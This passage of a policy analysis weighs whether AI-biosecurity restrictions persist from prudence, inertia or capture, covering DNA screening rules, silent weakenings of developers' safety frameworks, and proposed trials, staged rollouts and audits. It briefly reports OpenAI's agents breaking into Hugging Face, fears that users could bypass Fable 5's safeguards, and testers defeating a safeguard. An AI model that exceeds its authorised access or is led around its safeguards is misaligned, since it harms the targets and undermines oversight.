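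The same order had led to a rule on synthetic DNA. Suppliers had screened orders voluntarily since the mid-2000s, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this history as a progression of reactive steps. The main consortium of screening companies was thought to account for only about 80% of DNA synthesis (Science|Business, *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create*). In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which made buying from screening suppliers a condition of federal life-science funding. OSTP presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI.

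The framework remained in place only briefly after the order behind it ended. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office, said that agencies would revise or replace the framework. NTI records that the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. Although nobody had argued that the danger justified a gap, researchers had only an official promise in the meantime that the rules would change, and no new rules.

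Pressure to fill the gap came from several sides. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office published a letter asking OSTP whether the government was considering tighter rules on the trade in synthetic DNA (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make the DNA, signed an open letter for compulsory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. (The AI companies would bear little of the cost, and effective screening would let them rely somewhat less on their own filters.) Hopkins attributes the pressure to industry support, recent biosecurity incidents and a rare agreement between the parties on national security. In July the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that calls for monitoring the dangers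 of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The November policy is stricter than the framework it replaced. Suppliers used to attest to their own compliance, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test them and the screening software. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

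*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes experts who welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought a determined buyer could still evade the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers new DNA printers but not the many already in use, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

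### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

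The rewrite also changed how the company uses its thresholds. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, describes a shift in emphasis from whether a model has crossed a threshold to regular reports on overall risk. A practical reason was that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored near the top of many of the concrete tests, so those tests could not show how much further its abilities went. But a report on overall risk gives outsiders less to check than a threshold does. It also makes a condition for relaxing the rules harder to write, because nobody can say which result would meet it.

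Anthropic kept its classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons throughout this period. It was still running them on its new models in June, when it added a broader biology filter to Fable 5.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had suspended all access by 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. SecureBio reports that officials feared users could bypass the model's safeguards and reach the offensive abilities underneath, and that they raised this in informal conversations. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company switched it off worldwide in response.

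The department lifted the restriction within weeks but kept the right to reimpose it. The dispute was about the strength of the safeguards in general, and the wider debate over Anthropic's newest models that year was mainly about cybersecurity. The dispute still matters for biology because the filters on biological questions work the same way as those on cybersecurity questions, so a general method of defeating one might defeat the other.

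SecureBio's account mentions no test result behind either decision, and its staff complain that the government had no settled way of making them. Lifting the restriction was still easy to defend, because a department that can restore a restriction within hours loses little by lifting it while it learns more.

### Changes that companies did not announce

Public statements may be a poor guide to why restrictions change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who or what a commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether someone who read only the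 developer's own account of the revision would learn of it.

Eight of the 12 revisions came with such an account, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The developers left out 118 of these changes (30%). They mentioned the general kind of commitment for another 134 without saying how it had changed. On a strict standard, readers could not identify 64% of the changes.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. However, they also added 173 new commitments over the same period. If those count as tightening, a little under half of all the changes loosened something.

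Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had 86 material changes, more than any other revision in the study. By Zhu's count, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening the promises it had made on its own, but did not mention 27 of the changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

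Zhu's coding has weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first pass under Zhu's direction, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Two other Claude models recoded a sample and mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes an account left out, but they often disagreed about whether it described a change fully or only in part. The frameworks cover biology along with other dangers such as cyberattacks, and Zhu did not count the biological commitments separately. Zhu also stresses that a silent change is not necessarily concealed, since the people who write the summaries may describe only the changes they care about.

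California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions to these documents. Zhu argues that this is not enough and that developers should also have to list each change and its direction. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those after. Three revisions before and five after are too few to show that the law failed, but there is no sign that it helped.

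### Reasons for loosening

None of the loosenings on record followed a published finding that the biological threat had fallen.

| Loosening | Reason given | Biological threat estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: Trump revokes the order with the reporting duty | Barriers to American innovation | No new estimate cited |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition | Biological classifiers kept |
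| Summer 2026: Commerce Department lifts the Fable 5 restriction | None in SecureBio's account | Had just risen, by Anthropic's judgement |
| August 2026: Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter | Too many harmless questions blocked | CB-1 still treated as reached |

A loosening can be sensible even if p has not fallen, because the other quantities in the inequality can change. Narrowing the Fable 5 filter lowered c, and if the narrower filter stops nearly as many dangerous requests, it is a substitute that careful officials would adopt. The argument from competition is about r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cause $500 billion in losses, and that a pause costs a developer $5 billion a year and would remove 10% of the risk if attackers had no other model to use. If 90% of attackers would switch to a rival's model that helps them 90% as much, the pause removes only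 1.9% of the risk and breaks even when the yearly chance of an attack is about 53%. If the developer is far ahead and the rival's model gives only 30% of the help, the pause removes 7.3% of the risk and breaks even at about 14%. A pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead fits this reasoning.

The reasoning also serves the interests of the company that uses it. Every developer can point to the others as a reason not to pause, yet a promise to pause is most valuable to the public when keeping it is most expensive. Anthropic did not have to persuade anyone outside the company before it changed its mind. The White House's case for ending the reporting duty was weaker still, since the White House named a cost without estimating it and did not address the reports' value.

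Hong and colleagues published the novice trial in the same month as Anthropic's new policy. The trial was the best available reason to think that beginners gained less from the models than Anthropic had feared, and it gave the company a chance to loosen its restrictions based on evidence. Anthropic kept its biological classifiers. A disinterested official would probably have kept them too, because they added about 1% to computing costs and the estimate of uplift still allowed for a doubling.

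## Evidence that would settle the question for AI-bio restrictions

When Anthropic kept its biological classifiers after the novice trial, outsiders couldn't tell whether any result would have led the company to drop them. Anthropic promised to reconsider but left itself free to decide what would justify a change. Outsiders would have learned more if, before the trial, the company had written down what would lead it to drop the classifiers. Governments, companies and researchers could also collect other kinds of evidence within a few years.

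### Written relaxation conditions

Anyone can check for written conditions, because developers publish their safety frameworks and governments publish their laws. If several successive revisions contain no specific condition, officials are probably not weighing the rule.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty, and most only describe how a dissatisfied country may leave. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no end date. A country may withdraw on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events, though none has. The convention's permanence is weak evidence of inertia, since a ban on weapons that nobody should have does not need an end. AI-bio restrictions are different because most of the people they burden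 are doing legitimate work.

Finke proposes four criteria for the condition under which a cap on the computing power used to train AI would be relaxed, and they also suit biology. The condition should be accurate, which means it tracks the real danger even when people with money at stake try to meet it with little effort or to stop anyone from meeting it. It should be verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether someone has met it. It should preserve sovereignty, so that the parties can still act if their own assessment changes. Finally, it should have precedent in earlier agreements.

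Accuracy and verifiability usually trade off against each other. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy. The four-year review in the White House policy on DNA orders has the same weakness, since anyone can see whether the review took place but nobody knows what finding would lead to the rule being loosened. Finke rates progress in preparedness, such as better safety research and stronger public defences, high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. An absence of incidents is easy to check, but Finke considers it weak evidence that loosening would be safe. It is even weaker evidence for biological attacks, because a period without incidents under a restriction is equally likely whether or not the restriction works.

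A precise test can also give the wrong answer. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without anyone getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The system would therefore have met a condition based on the first exercise but not one based on the second.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains something close to a relaxation condition. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the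 claim that they are.

The clause covers a fall in r, which happens when attackers can switch to a rival's model, but not a fall in the threat itself. OpenAI also decides for itself whether overall risk has increased, so outsiders cannot easily verify that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. A rival's careless release is a valid reason to loosen a filter that no longer stops anyone, but the clause lets the least careful developer set OpenAI's minimum standard. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, outsiders should check for published evidence about the rival's model, because loosening without it would look more like a response to commercial pressure than prudence.

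OpenAI's definition of danger makes a different kind of loosening difficult. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help toward a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, neither better free tools elsewhere nor a null result like that of the novice trial, whose control group used the internet of 2025, can bring a model back below the threshold. The fixed baseline usefully stops each company from excusing its own model by pointing to everyone else's, but it leaves OpenAI without an obvious way to use reassuring evidence.

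OpenAI can drop a whole subject from its framework more easily. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because the harms did not meet these criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a less demanding category, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. It cited no finding that the danger had fallen. So OpenAI can move a danger out of the strictest category partly because it is hard to study, which would be a poor reason to relax a rule on biology.

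In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anyone will be able to compare the new version with the old one and see whether OpenAI has sharpened the clause, dropped it or made it easier to use.

Other developers' frameworks were vague when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without defining that, a company cannot show that a danger has fallen far enough to relax its restrictions. Many frameworks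 also leave the important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores cover only the written frameworks, not how the companies behaved, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

The laws that refer to these frameworks do little to fill the gap. As Stelling and colleagues describe them, the European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to supply a framework that meets certain criteria, and California requires large developers to publish one. By their account, neither requires companies to say when a safeguard may end. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company voluntarily included a condition for relaxing a safeguard, the fine could help enforce it, because loosening the safeguard before meeting the condition might count as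 a violation.

### Rules that respond to indicators

Conditions can tie a response to something observable. In 2025 the US National Academies recommended that the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute develop such an "if-then" strategy for biology. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the text. For example, if developers build AI models that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of bioweapon development. If researchers link large sets of viral sequences to data on how outbreaks spread, officials should watch for models that predict transmissibility.

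The argument for this approach is that blanket restrictions hinder research now to prevent abilities that may never appear. AI tools could already help design simple toxins in 2025, but according to the post, designing new self-replicating pathogens was far beyond them, and producing any agent still took a laboratory and expertise. Large biological datasets have to exist before anyone can train a capable model on them, so officials can watch the datasets for early warning and leave most research alone.

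It is hard to agree on when an indicator has tripped. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that generative AI had helped compose complete working genomes, and that 16 of the designs had become viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. Whether the Academies' condition is now met depends on whether 16 successes make the process "predictable" and whether viruses that infect only bacteria count. People who favour restrictions will say yes to both. The indicator's wording has to settle such questions in advance, or people will argue about the indicator instead of the rule.

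The Academies' examples all lead to closer attention when an ability appears. A condition for loosening restrictions would apply when tests fail to find one. For example, a developer might commit to narrowing its biology filter within 90 days if two independent trials of current models, each large enough to detect a doubling of beginners' success, find no such effect. The developer should also state in the same document what would lead it to restore the broader filter.

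### Uplift trials on current models

With so few people finishing, the novice trial was too small to satisfy a condition like that. To tell 12% success from 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (what statisticians call 80% power), each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. A slightly more exact formula gives about 355, or 710 people in all, which is more than four times the 153 whom Hong and colleagues recruited.

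Whether a doubling is the right thing to look for depends on how likely an attack by a beginner is without AI. Call that yearly chance p₀ and the uplift u. An unrestricted model then adds p₀ × (u − 1) to the risk. If a filter removes a share f of what the model adds, it is worth keeping when

f × p₀ × (u − 1) × L > c

The break-even uplift below assumes the running example's loss of $500 billion and cost of $50 million a year, and a filter that removes 80% of the added risk.

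| Yearly chance of a successful attack by a beginner without AI | Uplift at which the filter breaks even | People needed in each group to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.25 | about 4,400 |
| 0.0125% | 2 | about 355 |
| 0.002% | 7.25 | about 20 |

The last column assumes that 6% of people succeed with only the internet. Someone who believes the top row would keep the filter if the uplift were about 1.4, as the novice trial suggested, and no realistic trial could show that the uplift was below 1.25. Someone who believes the bottom row already has an answer for beginners using mid-2025 models, because an uplift of seven is far outside the trial's range. A new trial would matter most to people whose views fall between those two rows.

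At a hypothetical $20,000 per participant, the 710-person trial would cost about $14 million, less than the rule in the example costs in four months. If the trial found no difference, the odds against a doubling would rise nearly fivefold, whereas the 2025 trial raised them by a factor of about 1.5. Two such trials would both miss a real doubling only 4% of the time.

Researchers can use fewer participants by measuring easier steps. If 30% of beginners can do a step unaided, detecting a rise to 60% takes only about 42 people in each group. But it is hard to infer the overall effect from results on separate steps. A model that doubles success at one step may add nothing overall if beginners then fail at the next, while a 1.4-fold uplift at each of five independent steps multiplies to more than fivefold overall.

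A government body is best placed to run the trials, since it can ask for models with the filters off and has no product to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate. The British government recently gave it another £120 million (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, which misprints pounds as euros). In the United States, SecureBio wants independent testing of biological abilities for every model that the government buys or uses, and legal protection for developers who submit to testing and act on the results. Companies now often set the scope of outside tests themselves, and nobody requires them to respond to the findings.

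Officials who keep the restrictions as a hedge would commission these trials. If the restrictions stay in force for years and nobody commissions them, inertia is the better explanation. A developer that refuses testers access to its current model and then dismisses every null result as out of date would be protecting its conclusion from the evidence, whatever its reason.

Trials can overstate or understate the risk. A new model may come out before a trial's results are published, so a standing programme that recruits a new group for each generation of models would be more useful than one large study. Paid students may be less persistent than an attacker and less skilled at questioning a model. The table above assumes that AI changes only how often people succeed, but AI might also encourage more people to try. Trained biologists would need a separate trial.

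### Lifting a restriction in stages

Researchers cannot recruit attackers for a trial, but a developer that hosts its own model can relax a filter for some users or topics first and record what happens. Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Fable 5. After narrowing the filter, it began opening more of the model to vetted life scientists in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

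The developer needs a comparison group and a stopping rule to turn a gradual opening into an experiment. It could start with vetted researchers, then open low-risk topics to a random half of ordinary accounts, and leave the most sensitive subjects until last. The stopping rule sets in advance the result that would lead the developer to restore the filter. Suppose investigators normally confirm four alarming cases a quarter among the accounts in the experiment, and the developer agrees to restore the filter if they confirm ten or more in a quarter. If the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm in any quarter is under 1%. If it has tripled to 12, the chance of detecting the increase is 76% in the first quarter and 94% by the end of the second.

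The count covers attempts, which are common enough to compare. The developer can also see how much the filter was hindering users, for instance by checking whether researchers in the group without it finish more work. Lifting the filter in stages cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe. Even if lifting it raised the yearly chance of an attack tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, a year without an attack would still be 99.5% likely. It would take about 150 years without an attack to shift the odds by even a factor of two against such a rise.

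Vetted users are the people least likely to misuse the model, so finding no misuse in the first stage is weak evidence about the general public. A patient attacker could also wait until the developer had removed the filter completely. If investigators look harder at the accounts without the filter than at the others, they will find more misuse there, so the people who judge the cases should not know which group an account belongs to.

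They also need a definition of an alarming case, which is hard to write, as Anthropic's five biology cases show. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, a newsletter that campaigns against risky virus research, describes the reactions that *Science* collected. People with a background in security or public health tended to see a danger, while the biologist Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the work had to a state weapons programme. Wain-Hobson objects that all five groups had tried to hide who they were. If experts can disagree this much after months of investigation, a company that classified cases after seeing the totals could get almost any result it wanted.

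A company that moves to the next stage when the count stays low, and moves back when it rises, is acting as a careful decision maker would. If the first stage becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should, inertia is the likelier explanation. Changing the stopping rule partway through is a warning sign in either direction. The method works only for restrictions that can be reimposed, so it suits access to hosted models but not the release of model weights or pathogen data.

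### An independent audit of costs

The companies that run the filters supply nearly all the figures on the burdens the filters impose. An auditor could check the computing overhead, the rate of wrongful refusals among biologists, and approval times. Government audit offices already do this kind of work for public programmes. OpenAI has also begun letting in outside assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, but it did not list the safeguards' burden on biologists.

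Overhead figures vary enough to need checking. Anthropic puts the overhead of its latest classifiers at roughly 1%. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, adds about 20% in computing overhead. The two systems do different jobs, so the difference does not mean that one company is inefficient. An auditor could also overstate the overhead of biological restrictions by attributing all of a shared system to them. If OpenAI's monitoring also covers cyberattacks and misbehaving models, the relevant overhead is only what dropping the biological part would save, which might be a small fraction of the 20%.

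Lost research is harder to audit, but vetted-access programmes offer a way to do it. If 200 laboratories apply and the company has room for 100, it can choose them by lottery and admit the rest six months later. The difference in how much research the two groups complete in those months is a fair estimate of how much the restriction prevents at such laboratories. The estimate excludes students and small companies that never applied, so an auditor would have to survey them separately.

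If an audit found that a restriction had a low cost, that would support keeping the restriction even if nobody had reviewed it. A high cost would count against the restriction, and would be evidence of inertia if the developer or agency received the audit and changed nothing. If a developer disputes its own earlier figures only when it wants to loosen a rule, that is a reason to suspect corrosive capture.

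### Who pays the evaluators

All of these studies depend on a small group of specialists, and AI companies fund or employ many of them. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, combines £100 million from the government with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, stresses that the companies are not giving cash.

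Credits make the companies' share look larger than it is. If honouring a credit costs a company a quarter of the credit's list price, £200 million of credits costs the two companies £50 million. But credits may also give the companies more influence than the sum suggests, because the lab can spend them only on those companies' models and its methods may come to depend on those models. The lab's staff will also have trusted access that ordinary biologists lack, so they will have less reason to notice how much the restrictions hinder other people.

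The lab's first task is to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, so it isn't funded to estimate how dangerous AI models are. But if faster vaccines halved the loss from an attack, the break-even probability in the running example would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and some restrictions would no longer be worth keeping. This falls under Finke's category of progress in preparedness. It would be a good sign if the lab's scientists said publicly that those restrictions were no longer worth keeping, because a falling threat also weakens the argument for funding the lab.

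The government plans a scientific advisory committee for the lab and has promised details later. It should publish the members' financial interests when it names them, so that journalists don't have to uncover them, as they did with a United Nations panel on AI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after his newspaper exposed the panel's links to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

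Disclosure should cover jobs as well as grants. Reid notes that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the new lab on Anthropic's behalf, was the British prime minister's AI adviser until 2025. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, lead author on the study that found a fourfold uplift on written biology tasks, joined OpenAI a few months after publishing it, according to Hindustan Times. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, since few people have the necessary expertise and most of the jobs are at AI companies. Biosecurity groups have interests too. SecureBio designs tests of biological ability and argues that the government should require more testing.

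Lobbying records matter at least as much as funding. Drafts, meeting logs and submissions could supply the evidence of deliberate influence that Carpenter and Moss require. For instance, they might show that a company proposed the exact wording that shut out open-weight rivals and that officials adopted it without a safety reason. The same records would also show which firms wanted a useful rule removed.

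An estimate's funding source is weak evidence of bias. A better check is to give evaluators with different funders the same data and compare their estimates. If researchers paid by companies, governments and biosecurity charities reach similar estimates of uplift, funding has little effect on the results. If the estimates match the funders' interests, officials should discount them and pay for a study of their own. Estimates that agree could still be wrong, because researchers who trained together and read the same papers can make the same mistake.

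### The evidence set against the two explanations

| Evidence | Who could collect it | Points to prudence | Points to inertia or capture | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written relaxation conditions | Anyone who reads the frameworks and laws | A specific condition, kept when someone meets it | None after several revisions, or one that moves when someone is about to meet it | Vague wording, or a test that developers learn to pass |
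| Uplift trials on current models | Government institutes with access to unfiltered models | Officials commission them and act on the result | Nobody commissions one, or developers refuse access | Old models, small groups, unskilled users |
| Staged lifting | Developers, with outside judges | The company follows its stopping rule in both directions | A pilot that never ends, or a rule changed midway | Patient attackers, uneven searching, disputed cases |
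| Audit of costs | Audit offices, embedded assessors | Low costs, or changes after a high figure | High costs and no response | Shared costs, research that nobody started |
| Disclosure of funding and lobbying | Governments, journalists | Differently funded evaluators agree | Estimates follow the funders, or rules follow an industry's draft | A small field with shared assumptions |

Inertia and capture share a column because these studies distinguish them from prudence more easily than from each other. The main exception is lobbying records, which can separate capture from inertia because an agency that has forgotten a rule holds no meetings about it.

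### Questions that no feasible evidence would answer

Some of the quantities in the keep-or-drop rule would remain guesses even if governments and companies did all of this work. No study can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack without the restrictions. Researchers can estimate how many people ask for dangerous help and how much a model improves their work, but they have to use judgement to estimate how often this would lead to a completed attack. Nor can anyone count the people who would have tried but didn't because they expected a company to report them.

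The size of the worst loss also can't be determined, and the average loss depends heavily on it. Past pandemics give some guidance about natural diseases, but an engineered disease might be milder or far worse.

Knowledge of current models will always leave some doubt about the next ones. Trials can show how quickly uplift grew between past generations, and developers can test a new model before releasing it, but neither kind of test shows what people will be able to do with that model after a year of practice.

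Finally, better measurement would clarify one disagreement without settling it. Two officials could accept the same figures for the chance of an attack, the loss, and the treatments that a restriction delays, and still differ on how much extra weight to give a rare disaster that might kill millions. Mueller and Stewart would give it no weight beyond its expected loss. Voters may want to give it more, and a trial cannot show that they are wrong.
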